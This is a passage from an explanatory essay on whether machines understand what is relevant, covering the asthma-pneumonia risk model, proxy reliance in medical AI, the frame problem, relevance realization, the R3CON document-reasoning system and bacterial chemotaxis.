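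About 11 per cent of the patients died. Among the tenth whom the models rated most likely to survive, no more than about half a per cent died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another. Based on these figures, any of the models might have seemed a good way to choose which patients to send home.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a model that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The project's researchers asked the doctors about this at their next meeting. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 account of the project, the doctors thought it over and said the pattern was probably real.

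They explained that asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, and that hospitals knew this and usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek medical help sooner. The model had found a true correlation between asthma and survival, but the asthma itself did not protect the patients.

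An accurate prediction could lead to a fatal decision. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without.

| | Deaths with the usual hospital care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 50 | 300 |
| 1,000 patients without asthma | 110 | 130 |

Every patient in the project's records had been in hospital, so a model trained on them could learn only the first column. It would correctly predict fewer deaths among the patients with asthma. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 beds and sends home the group with the lower predicted risk. Then 300 patients with asthma die at home and 110 of the others die in hospital, 410 in total. If the hospital did the opposite, 50 patients with asthma and 130 others would die, 180 in total. Following the model therefore leads to 230 more deaths, even though its predictions about hospital patients are exactly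 right.

Those predictions would remain right as long as hospitals kept treating patients the same way. An insurer who wants to know how many customers with asthma will die of pneumonia needs the first column. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore calls the original model correct for insurance but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

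A doctor knows that a patient with asthma would be in great danger without the care that such patients usually get. The model has no variable for that care, so it would give the same low estimate of her risk of death whether she was going to intensive care or back to her flat. It had learned the probability of death given asthma, but the decision about where to treat her depended on the probability of death given asthma and, in Pearl's notation, do(send home).

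The test scores could not have revealed this, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same sort of care. More records of that kind would not have helped either. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network improved little once it had about 3,000 training cases, and even a million more hospital patients would have included nobody treated at home. They had asked for careful checks before anyone relied on the predictions, preferably through randomised trials. But it would have been unethical to send a random half of patients with asthma home to see how many died.

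The doctors had never seen the results of such a trial either, but they could answer the question from what they knew about physiology and other patients. Asthma narrows the airways and pneumonia fills parts of the lungs with fluid, so someone with both has less capacity to spare. Because the doctors knew this, they realized that the low death rate needed an explanation.

### What the repair added

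On one of the project's datasets, neural networks were clearly more accurate than the simpler methods, but they had probably learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct that, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because nobody could inspect them to find out what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective and recommended sending them home.

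The researchers chose logistic regression instead, a method that gives each fact a weight and adds the weights. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see asthma's weight and change it from negative to positive.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the same 14,199 records. It assigns a separate risk score to each fact about a patient, and to some pairs of facts, and a doctor can inspect each score on a graph. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had a lower risk because doctors treat them sooner and more aggressively. An expert can delete such a score or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model.

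The repaired model would give safer advice about patients with asthma, but the doctor, rather than the model, would understand the reason for the repair, just as the engineer understands the reason for an alarm on a flat nitrate reading. Caruana and colleagues warn that their models are still based on correlation, even though the graphs can seem to show causes. A readable model helps people apply their own understanding to it.

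A model could come closer to answering the causal question if it represented treatment separately. It would need one path from asthma to a higher risk of death and another from asthma, through intensive care, to a lower risk. Someone could then use it to estimate what would happen without intensive care. EQUATION had the same advantage over LOOK-UP, because it also represented separately the things that can vary independently. Building such a model would require evidence about what happens to patients without intensive care, which these records did not contain.

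How much the original model understood depends on the account of understanding used. It arguably meets all four of Freeborn's conditions for one property, the risk of death under usual care, because it tracked a real regularity and predicted new cases well. Woodward's question shows that it did not understand how asthma affects that risk. Both verdicts seem right, and the danger came from using the model for a decision that required understanding asthma's effect.

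### Whether newer medical AI still relies on proxies

The pneumonia models were small and their records were old, but modern systems show a similar problem. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on widely used sets of medical questions that combine text with images such as scans. When the researchers removed the images, the models often still chose the right answer. Trivial changes to a question's wording or layout could change their answers. The models also gave convincing but flawed explanations.

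A correct answer without the image isn't always a sign of a fault. A good doctor can sometimes guess what a scan will show from the patient's age and symptoms. But if a question is meant to test whether a model can read a scan, a correct answer without the scan is no evidence that it can. The model may have relied on the way examiners phrase such questions, or on which diagnosis usually goes with a certain history. These proxies for what the scan shows would fail for a patient whose scan was unusual.

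The leading models of 2025 therefore still used proxies in this way, although they contained vastly more medical knowledge than the pneumonia models. Most of them could presumably have explained why asthma makes pneumonia dangerous. Companies have since released much stronger models, and the results for GPT-5 may not apply to them. Higher scores on the same questions would not show that these models have stopped relying on proxies, because a model can also raise its score by using proxies better. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests with missing or altered images.

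### Choosing well and saying why

People can also succeed without being able to explain how, and can explain what they should do but still not do it. The best-known evidence comes from a card game called the Iowa gambling task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose cards from four decks without being told how the decks differ. In two of the decks, every card wins $100, but occasional large penalties mean that players lose an average of $250 for every ten cards. In the other two, every card wins only $50, but the penalties are smaller and players gain an average of $250 for every ten cards.

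Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask what the players thought was going on. They also measured tiny changes in the players' sweating.

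The healthy players soon began to sweat slightly more before taking a card from a bad deck, and they started to avoid those decks before they could say anything was wrong with them. By about the fiftieth card, they all reported a hunch that the bad decks were riskier. Seven of the ten eventually explained why, and the other three chose well without ever explaining it.

The patients showed no such sweating before they chose. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad and correctly explained why, but they kept choosing badly. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide good decisions before conscious knowledge is available, and that knowledge may not be enough without them.

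Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim that the healthy players had chosen well without knowing why. The original study asked broad questions, such as what the players knew about the game and how they felt about it, so a player could have a fairly good idea of which decks paid best and not mention it. Maia and McClelland repeated the game with 20 healthy people and asked specific questions, such as how much each deck won or lost on average.

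The players knew much more than Bechara and colleagues had thought. When they chose well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge of the decks to explain the choice. They also reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. This removes the main reason for thinking that the good choices came before the conscious knowledge, though it does not prove that the knowledge caused them. The same problem can arise when testing any system by asking it to explain itself, since a vague question can fail to reveal knowledge that a precise one would.

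Even if the challenge is right, three patients could still explain the game but played it badly. Maia and McClelland suggest a different reason for this. The bad decks look better at first because the large wins come before the large penalties, so a player has to abandon an early preference. The patients may have found that hard, with or without bodily signals. On either explanation, they could say why the decks were bad and could probably have said what would happen if the penalties were smaller. They understood the game by Woodward's standard and most of Hills', but this understanding did not control which cards they picked.

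## Why a fixed list of relevant variables runs out

Everything that affected the card players' winnings was in the four decks in front of them, an advantage people rarely have outside games. The pneumonia models also used a fixed list of variables, but that list left out how intensively the hospital treated each patient.

A longer list would have helped in that case, but no list could cover everything that might matter to a patient, because relevance changes with the situation. A power cut hardly matters to a patient reading in bed but could kill one on a ventilator. A program could instead check everything for relevance each time it acts, but that quickly takes too much computation.

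### The original frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when they wanted to use logic to work out the results of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with a red object in a house. One rule gives an object a new colour when someone paints it, and another gives it a new position when someone moves it. Suppose a robot paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The robot can deduce from these rules that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because nothing in them rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

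A programmer can add statements, called frame axioms, saying that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a robot with M actions and N properties to track needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements, most of them too obvious for people to mention.

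Logicians looked for a way to state just once that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they change. This was hard because the rule has endless exceptions (moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour), and in classical logic a new statement can never cancel an old conclusion. They developed logics that allow exceptions, and according to the encyclopedia entry, the technical problem is more or less solved.

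Philosophers took up a broader problem under the same name. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how anything that isn't magical can think and act in ways sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration of the broader problem comes from Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this information, but it had worked out only the intended effect of pulling the wagon, so it missed that the bomb would come along.

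The designers' next robot, R1D1, also deduces the side effects of its actions. It establishes that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. Its deductions are sound, and with enough time it might have reached the one about the bomb.

The designers then give a third robot, R2D1, a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, and when they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications. The labels save it no time, because it has to find each implication before it can list it as one to ignore, and this bomb explodes as well.

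The bomb's danger follows from two facts together, that the bomb is on the wagon and that things on a wagon move with it, so a robot that examines facts one at a time would miss the danger. Suppose a robot has stored 10,000 facts and takes a thousandth of a second to examine one fact or one pair. It could examine every single fact in ten seconds, but the roughly 50 million pairs would take almost 14 hours. Dennett thinks people know trillions of things, including that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest.

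Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its action, such as 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon and 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room. R1D1 would still have failed, because these probabilities don't indicate which of the two it should consider. Understanding why things on a wagon move with it would not have helped either, because R1D1 could already have answered a question about the bomb if someone had asked.

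### Stereotypes and what lies behind them

People seem to ignore most of what they know without first examining it. McCarthy illustrated this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A listener suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and when told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. However many possibilities the puzzler ruled out, the listener could raise another, but most people don't need any of them ruled out.

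The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank tried to give programs this ability with stereotypes, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A script for a restaurant might include ordering, eating and paying. A program using this script looks for those events, assumes they happened in the normal way, and ignores details such as the wallpaper. Dennett describes this as solving the program's likely frame problems in advance.

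A fixed list works well while the world fits the stereotype behind it. When it doesn't, programs that rely on the list usually cannot recover, and a designer has to add a provision for the particular case, such as the alarm for a flat nitrate reading. People rely on stereotypes too, and they also overlook many things. Dennett mentions people who carefully rehearse moving a piano and then meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. But he thinks people also have a deeper understanding to fall back on when the stereotype fails.

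Suppose the lettuce grower hangs a shade cloth over the greenhouse in a hot week, and the alarm goes off because the nitrate reading has hardly moved for days. The controller's list of variables doesn't include shade cloths. But the grower knows that shaded plants grow more slowly and take up less nitrate, so she can see that the cloth may explain the flat reading and that the electrode may be fine. Because she knows why nitrate matters to a plant, she can recognise relevant facts that nobody listed. She still has to think of the cloth at the right moment, which is where R1D1 failed.

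### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought supplying more facts was the wrong remedy. The encyclopedia entry explains his reason with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. An engineer could store a list of relevant facts for each context, but the robot would then need to recognise which context it was in. It could recognise the context only from features of its situation, and the relevance of those features would depend on some broader context. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". A statement that a fact is relevant in some context is another fact, and the robot has to work out when to use it.

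Wheeler reports that Dreyfus, who was influenced by the philosopher Martin Heidegger, traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. A person at home in a kitchen is familiar with how things there behave and doesn't consult descriptions of them. Dreyfus saw a possible mechanism for this familiarity in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which past experience shapes the brain's activity so that it tends to settle into one of several patterns, each suited to a type of response. He was less impressed by Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s and 1990s, which worked without a central description of the world. He objected that they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and so avoided the frame problem without solving it.

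The regress is a serious objection to any system that finds what is relevant by looking up rules, but it doesn't obviously apply to other systems. As the encyclopedia entry points out, Dreyfus himself never explained how familiarity allows people to work out what is relevant in a new situation. Dennett insists that anyone who wants to explain how people think has to face the frame problem. If experience can shape a brain so that it responds to the relevant features without looking up a rule, training might do the same for a network.

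There are also ways to make checking faster. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and contribute to a shared "global workspace", with no central searcher like R2D1. A transformer's attention heads are parallel in a different way. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a head that compares each token with itself and those before it makes about 50 million comparisons, roughly as many as the robot makes with 10,000 facts. Each comparison is a short calculation rather than a proof, so a modern chip can do them all in a small fraction of a second.

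When each check takes little computation, some problems that would have defeated R2D1 become manageable, but an attention head can compare only what is already in its text. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about search engines. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins almost instantly, but somebody first has to realise that the problem calls for bananas and mandolins.

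### An argument that cognition is not computation

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) goes further than Dreyfus and argues that no algorithm could completely capture how living things find what is relevant. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, a co-author, had earlier named this process relevance realisation.

1. An algorithm works in a "small world", a formal setting that someone has defined in advance and in which every problem is already well defined.
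2. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill defined and there is no limit to what might be relevant. They must turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before they can apply any rules to it.
3. This process cannot be completely formalised.
4. It is therefore not an algorithm, and since agency and cognition depend on it, they are not computation at root.

The first premise can mean two things. One is that a program can deal only with variables that a programmer listed. This is true of the tank controller, but training has made it false of many programs. Nobody specified a board for the Othello network, but it still developed internal states that corresponded to the squares.

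Jaeger and colleagues take a broader view, in which the predefined frame may be implicit. They also apply the premise to learning systems, because a person supplies the target that the system learns to reach. In their view, giving a program several frames and rules for choosing between them would only create one larger frame.

In this broader sense the premise is hard to deny, but it also excludes much less. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Its designers have fixed in advance all 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens that it could receive or produce, but they have not read those texts or decided what is relevant in any of them. A frame that fixes only a system's possible inputs and outputs leaves almost everything about relevance to be determined by training. Organisms have such frames too, since a toad's eye has a limited number of cells and responds only to certain kinds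 of light.

A frame can still do harm by leaving out an input. A controller whose only input is an electrode will never learn that a plant's leaves are relevant, however good its learning method is. A program that can search for documents or request another measurement is less limited, but it still has to detect that something is missing.

**Whether a bacterium frames its problems.** The frame problem supports the second premise for people, who have to decide what kind of problem they are facing. Jaeger and colleagues extend it to all living things, such as a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins by changing how its flagella move. They say that the bacterium has no awareness or intentions and very little flexibility, and that its responses are habits that evolved through trial and error over countless generations.

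But then it is unclear which ill-defined problem the individual bacterium makes well-defined. Natural selection appears to have defined the problem before the bacterium existed, much as a designer did for the controller. If an inherited routine counts as relevance realisation, there is some reason to count a routine that a network acquired in training too. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the bacterium's goal of staying alive is its own, whereas people impose a machine's goals on it. Where the goals come from may be important, but it is a separate question from whether an algorithm can frame a problem.

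**What resists formalisation.** Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons for the third premise. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might be relevant in a large world. Relevant features share no property that would define them. And if an organism had to search for the right way to limit its search, it would need another search to limit that one, and so on without end.

These are good reasons to give up on a complete theory of what is relevant in every situation, but weaker reasons to think that no procedure can find what is relevant in most of the situations it meets. People and programs both recognise chairs, even though there may be no visible feature that all chairs share. The regress has to stop somewhere in organisms too, presumably at a process that limits the search without conducting another one. An opponent can ask why training could not produce such a process in a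 network.

Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They ask whether it is surprising that the world resists formalisation if even mathematics does. This is an analogy, though, and the theorem doesn't show that a program must fail at any practical task, such as noticing a bomb on a wagon.

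A second line of support comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that the parts of a living thing produce one another in a circle that no algorithm can fully capture. Matteo Mossio and colleagues replied in 2009 by simulating Rosen's model in the lambda calculus, a standard formal system for describing computation. Jaeger and colleagues answer that the simulation only repeats operations on symbols, while an organism physically builds its own parts. They also agree with Mossio that Rosen's claim about computability missed the point, and say the issue is whether life can be formalised. This answer protects their view of organisms, but it makes the argument depend more on what a system is made of and how it maintains itself than on which problems it can solve.

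**From "not formalisable" to "not achievable".** Even if the first three premises are true and cognition is not computation, it does not follow that a computer cannot do what cognition does. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) distinguishes between being able to model a system computationally and the system itself computing. Its example, from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. Most people would agree that the governor doesn't calculate anything and just moves the way it was built to move. A computer could regulate the engine too, although one that followed an algorithmic version of the governor would reportedly do it much worse.

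The example supports Jaeger and colleagues on one point, that a successful model of the mind would not prove that the mind is a computer. It also shows a gap in the argument against machines, because a computer can do a job that something else does without computing. How well it does the job has to be tested. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take seriously the idea that life and cognition may exceed what algorithms can do. But they point out that the existing proofs of undecidability in physics (proofs that no algorithm can settle some question) concern mathematical models involving some form of infinity, and that nobody has proved the same of nature.

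Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate relevance realisation and approximate parts of it, but they call it a pipe dream to build purely algorithmic systems that think and act like human beings. Their argument doesn't support so strong a claim about action unless they can show that every approximation will fall short in some way that matters. Forecasters can warn people about a storm even though no model captures the atmosphere completely. A program that picks the relevant document out of a thousand has really done the task, whether or not it works as an organism does, so the objection that a simulated storm makes nobody wet doesn't apply to it.

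An online review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* replies instead that the paper's idea of computation is too narrow. The reviewer thinks Jaeger and colleagues consider only conventional computers and Turing machines, the simple abstract machines that define what an algorithm can compute. He proposes including networks of machines that run in parallel under changing rules, and concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning it computes things no Turing machine could.

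This keeps the word "computation" but concedes most of what Jaeger and colleagues wanted. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that every general model of computation found so far has the same power as a Turing machine. If finding what is relevant needed hypercomputation, ordinary computers would still be unable to do it.

### Software built on the same theory

In *Realize What Matters* (September 2026), Theologitis, Light and colleagues at the University of Washington describe R3CON, a system that answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. R3CON applies two ideas from the work of Vervaeke and of Jaeger and colleagues: relevance depends on the task, and it changes as someone learns more about the material.

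R3CON starts with a question and a set of documents. In the first round, a language model reads each document separately and summarises what it contributes to answering the question. In the second round, the model rereads each original document along with the first-round summaries of all the others. It doesn't see its earlier summary of the same document, so that a mistake in that summary won't affect the second reading.

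The model then chooses a structure for the information, such as a table or a hierarchy, and rereads the documents to fill it in. Finally, it writes and runs small programs to work out the answer from the summaries and the structured data.

Theologitis and colleagues demonstrate this with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries, newspaper reports and a ship's log. They divided it into 46 documents and asked how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. The answer is 13, nine of whom were the crew of the ship *Demeter*. The captain's death is easy to miss because the evidence is split between two documents. In the last entry of his log, he is alive and plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper report in another document describes an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship.

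After the first round, the summary of the newspaper report mentioned an unnamed dead helmsman, and in the summary of the log the captain was still alive after his final entry. After the second round, both summaries included the captain's death. The newspaper report had mentioned the rope around the corpse's hands from the start, but only a reader who knew about the captain's plan could tell from it that the corpse was his.

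None of the nine other systems that Theologitis and colleagues tested identified every victim. StructRAG converted each document into a table separately and dropped the captain's plan, which had seemed unimportant when it processed the log. MemAgent read everything once in order, and the crew's deaths disappeared from its running notes before it reached the evidence that Dracula was aboard. The language model inside R3CON also answered wrongly when given the whole novel at once. Like R1D1, it had all the facts it needed but did not connect them.

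R3CON also did well on two large sets of questions about real documents, where each answer depends on information from many places. The strongest rival was StructRAG on the first set and a coding agent on the second.

| | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3CON | 70.64% | 37.43% |
| Strongest of the nine other systems | 50.76% | 29.01% |
| Difference in percentage points | 19.88 | 8.42 |
| R3CON without the relevance summaries | 52.58% | 23.96% |
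| R3CON without the chosen structure | 63.22% | 32.97% |

Removing the summaries hurt performance the most, which is good evidence that selecting information for a particular task helps. The evidence for rereading is weaker. R3CON scored about as well with one round of summaries as with two, and a third brought no consistent improvement. In the first round, the model has no other summaries to consult, so it summarises each document in isolation. However, the one-round version returns to the documents later, when it fills in the chosen structure with all the summaries available, and that may be enough for most questions. The *Dracula* example shows that a second round can reveal a connection, but it doesn't show that many questions need a second round.

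A stronger model can also do much of this work without the special procedure. Theologitis and colleagues gave the CorpusQA documents to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the much larger model Claude Sonnet 5, without prescribing how to search them. Claude Code scored 70 per cent and R3CON scored 71, but Claude Code cost 3.7 times as much.

### Where the task comes from

R3CON's results count against the narrow reading of Jaeger and colleagues' first premise. No programmer listed ropes or helmsmen as relevant to a count of Dracula's victims. The model also structured the problem itself, separating deaths on the voyage from deaths during the stay in England. An algorithm therefore did at least part of the work of turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one.

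It did so under much easier conditions than R2D1 faced. R3CON goes through every document in every round, which is feasible because the collection is limited and there is no bomb to set a deadline. Theologitis and colleagues acknowledge that something as large as the open web would require a more selective system. On Loong, R3CON still got more than 60 per cent of the questions wrong.

R3CON also receives its question from someone else. If a user had asked what the *Demeter* was carrying, the boxes of earth in the hold would have been relevant and the corpse at the helm would not. R3CON would have processed that question in the same way. An investigator reading the same papers might decide that finding Dracula was more urgent than counting the dead, and change the question. R3CON has no step that compares the question it was given with others it could pursue.

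More capable agents do set themselves smaller tasks. One of the nine rival systems lets a language model call copies of itself to handle parts of a problem. But those smaller tasks still serve the one the user supplied. A user could also tell a program to invent its own questions and rank them by importance, but the program would then need a measure of importance. Jaeger and colleagues believe this chain of goals and measures can end only in a living thing, whose goals arise from its need to keep itself going. R3CON's scores can't settle that, because every question in the tests came from a person.

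## Whether things can matter only to a living system

Nothing happens to R3CON if it miscounts Dracula's victims, but a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way may starve. Some philosophers think this difference explains why things can matter to a bacterium but not to a program. In their view, the bacterium has an intrinsic goal, one that arises from its own organisation rather than from a designer or user.

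### The argument from self-maintenance

The idea that things can matter only to a living system goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in the 1960s that a living thing, unlike a stone, must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to go on existing. Andreas Weber, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo later made the idea part of enactivism, a school that explains the mind through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings.

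1. The parts of a living thing break down, and it has to keep remaking them from the matter and energy it takes in. If it stops for long, it ceases to exist.
2. Some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it, so they are good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks of them.
3. Sugar helps a bacterium to continue. It is therefore food for the bacterium and not merely a chemical.
4. A programmed monitor does not remake its own parts, and its existence does not depend on what it measures or does.
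5. Nothing is therefore good or bad for the monitor, however much its readings matter to people.

Thompson gives the example of sucrose, which is food only in relation to an organism that can use it. A chemist can therefore describe the molecule completely without mentioning food. A hospital's risk alarm has no such relation to blood pressure. The alarm keeps working if the patient dies, and it would work just as well on invented numbers.

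The step from the first premise to the second is open to doubt. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it has wax and oxygen, but few people would say that a draught is bad for the flame. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, answers that an outside force keeps a flame or a river going, whereas evolution has given organisms an internal drive to maintain and repair themselves. A thirsty animal, for example, travels a long way to find water.

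Di Paolo had made a related amendment in 2005. He argued that whether a system remakes itself settles only whether it is alive or dead. For things to go better or worse for it while it is alive, it must also be able to respond when it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and turn back. He called this ability adaptivity.

The amendment makes part of the argument testable, and biologists had done the relevant experiments long before. If a bacterium swims towards sugar because of what the sugar does for it, the sugar's value influences its behaviour. But if it would swim just as readily towards something useless, the sugar may be good for it without that affecting where it goes.

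### Running and tumbling

*Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) is a gut bacterium that swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the flagella all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When the flagella briefly reverse, the bundle falls apart and the cell tumbles, ending up pointed in a more or less random new direction.

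The cell cannot steer towards food, but it can change how long its runs last. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes how runs become longer when conditions improve and shorter when they worsen. Suppose runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second. After ten runs in each direction, the cell has swum towards the food for 15 seconds and away from it for 10, a net gain of 5 seconds' worth of distance, even though it chose every direction at random. This movement along a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis.

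To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether conditions are improving. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Hazelbauer, 2012) explains that receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme that produces a chemical signal for tumbling. When an attractant such as the amino acid serine binds to a receptor, the enzyme slows down and the cell tumbles less. A slower reaction then modifies the receptor and returns the enzyme to its usual activity. The delay of about four seconds works as a brief memory, so the cell responds to a rise in serine but soon stops responding to a steady level.

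### Swimming towards the useless

The biochemist Julius Adler began studying this behaviour at the University of Wisconsin in 1960. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2025) describes an early demonstration in which he put *E. coli* in the centre of a plate of soft jelly containing food. The cells used up the food around them and moved outwards in an expanding ring to where there was more.

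The ring does not show why food attracts the cells. Many biologists at the time thought that bacteria responded to the benefit a chemical provided, but the bacteria might instead have recognised the chemical itself. Tests with ordinary food cannot distinguish these explanations, because food both binds to the cell and feeds it.

In 1969, Adler tested whether *E. coli* must metabolise a chemical to be attracted to it. He used chemicals that resemble the sugar galactose but that the bacteria cannot break down, and mutants that could not metabolise galactose or even concentrate it inside the cell. Bacteria still swam towards chemicals that did not benefit them, and they ignored some chemicals that they used extensively as food. Hazelbauer, who joined Adler's laboratory as a student while Adler was preparing this work, writes that the response was "independent of benefit".

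Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list other findings from the same work. Attractants still attracted cells that already had something to metabolise. Structurally similar chemicals interfered with one another's attraction but not with that of unrelated chemicals, as expected if they were competing for the same receptor. Some mutants lost their attraction to a chemical without losing the ability to use it. Hazelbauer, Mesibov and Adler (1969), in *Escherichia coli Mutants Defective in Chemotaxis toward Specific Chemicals*, reported one such mutant, which was far less attracted to serine than normal cells were but took up and metabolised serine with no detectable defect.

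The mutant that cannot use galactose is in much the same position as the lettuce controller with the fouled electrode. Its receptors work and its motors respond correctly to them, but it swims towards a sugar that will not feed it. Nothing in this pathway detects whether the galactose benefits the cell.

Benefit does help to explain why *E. coli* has these receptors. According to Colin and colleagues, the strongest attractants are often the nutrients that bacteria consume first, and bacteria that can now break down a pollutant also seem to have evolved an attraction to it. Natural selection appears to have matched the receptors to the benefits, so the reason for the response is what Dennett would call a free-floating rationale. The match is sometimes indirect. *Bacillus subtilis* seems to follow amino acids and ethanol because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter, rather than for their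 own food value.

Later work qualified Adler's conclusion. He had found that glycerol, which *E. coli* metabolises extensively, did not attract it, but Zhulin and colleagues later observed attraction at similar concentrations. *E. coli* also responds to a few other substances, including oxygen and the amino acid proline, through their effects on its energy supply. Some of its responses therefore depend on metabolism, though most do not.

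### Bacteria that respond to the benefit

*Azospirillum brasilense* lives in soil around the roots of cereals and grasses. Alexandre, Greer and Zhulin (2000), in *Energy Taxis Is the Dominant Behavior in Azospirillum brasilense*, tested its response to chemicals that roots release. They measured how fast a population grew on each chemical and how long the cells swam smoothly (with fewer changes of direction) after a dose of it.

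| Chemical | Time for the population to double | Length of the swimming response |
|---|---|---|
| Malate | 120 minutes | 78 seconds |
| Fructose | 150 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Galactose | 295 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Proline | 495 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Glycerol | 770 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Alanine | 820 minutes | 10 seconds |

The cells generally responded for longer to chemicals that were better food. Chemicals that could not support growth did not attract them at all. These included sorbose, which resembles fructose but which *A. brasilense* cannot metabolise. *E. coli*, by contrast, had swum towards the galactose analogue even though it could not metabolise it.

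Alexandre and colleagues then interfered with the cells' metabolism. Sodium fluoride prevents *A. brasilense* from growing on fructose but not on malate. After 45 minutes in fluoride, the cells could no longer use fructose and stopped responding to it, though they still responded normally to malate. Soaking them in sorbose had the same selective effect. The sorbose might have just blocked a receptor for fructose, but this is a less likely explanation for the effect of fluoride, which acts on metabolism.

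The response also depended on how well fed the cells were. Starved cells responded more strongly to every attractant. Cells that had built up an internal energy store ignored all of them, although they could still swim and avoid repellents. Like the salt-deprived rats, the cells prioritized a chemical according to how much they needed it.

The signal seems to come from the electron transport system, a chain of molecules that passes electrons from food to oxygen and releases energy on the way. A drug that blocked the chain acted as a repellent. When the researchers supplied electrons beyond the block, the cells swam smoothly for about 27 seconds, as if they had met food.

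Even this response relies on a proxy. In *Coupling metabolism and chemotaxis-dependent behaviours by energy taxis receptors*, Alexandre (2010) explains that such bacteria use the same kind of signalling pathway as *E. coli*, but with receptors that monitor the cell's energy state. They therefore seek the place where their metabolism runs best, which may not be where a chemical is most concentrated. Energy is a much closer proxy for benefit than the shape of a sugar molecule, but it is still imperfect, since a substance that kept the electrons flowing while it damaged the cell's DNA would presumably attract *A. brasilense*. In *Specific Root Exudate Compounds Sensed by Dedicated Chemoreceptors Shape Azospirillum brasilense Chemotaxis*, O'Neal, Vo and Alexandre (2020) found that the bacterium also detects some root chemicals with specialised receptors, so it does not rely entirely on its energy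 state.

### A simulated cell with no sensors

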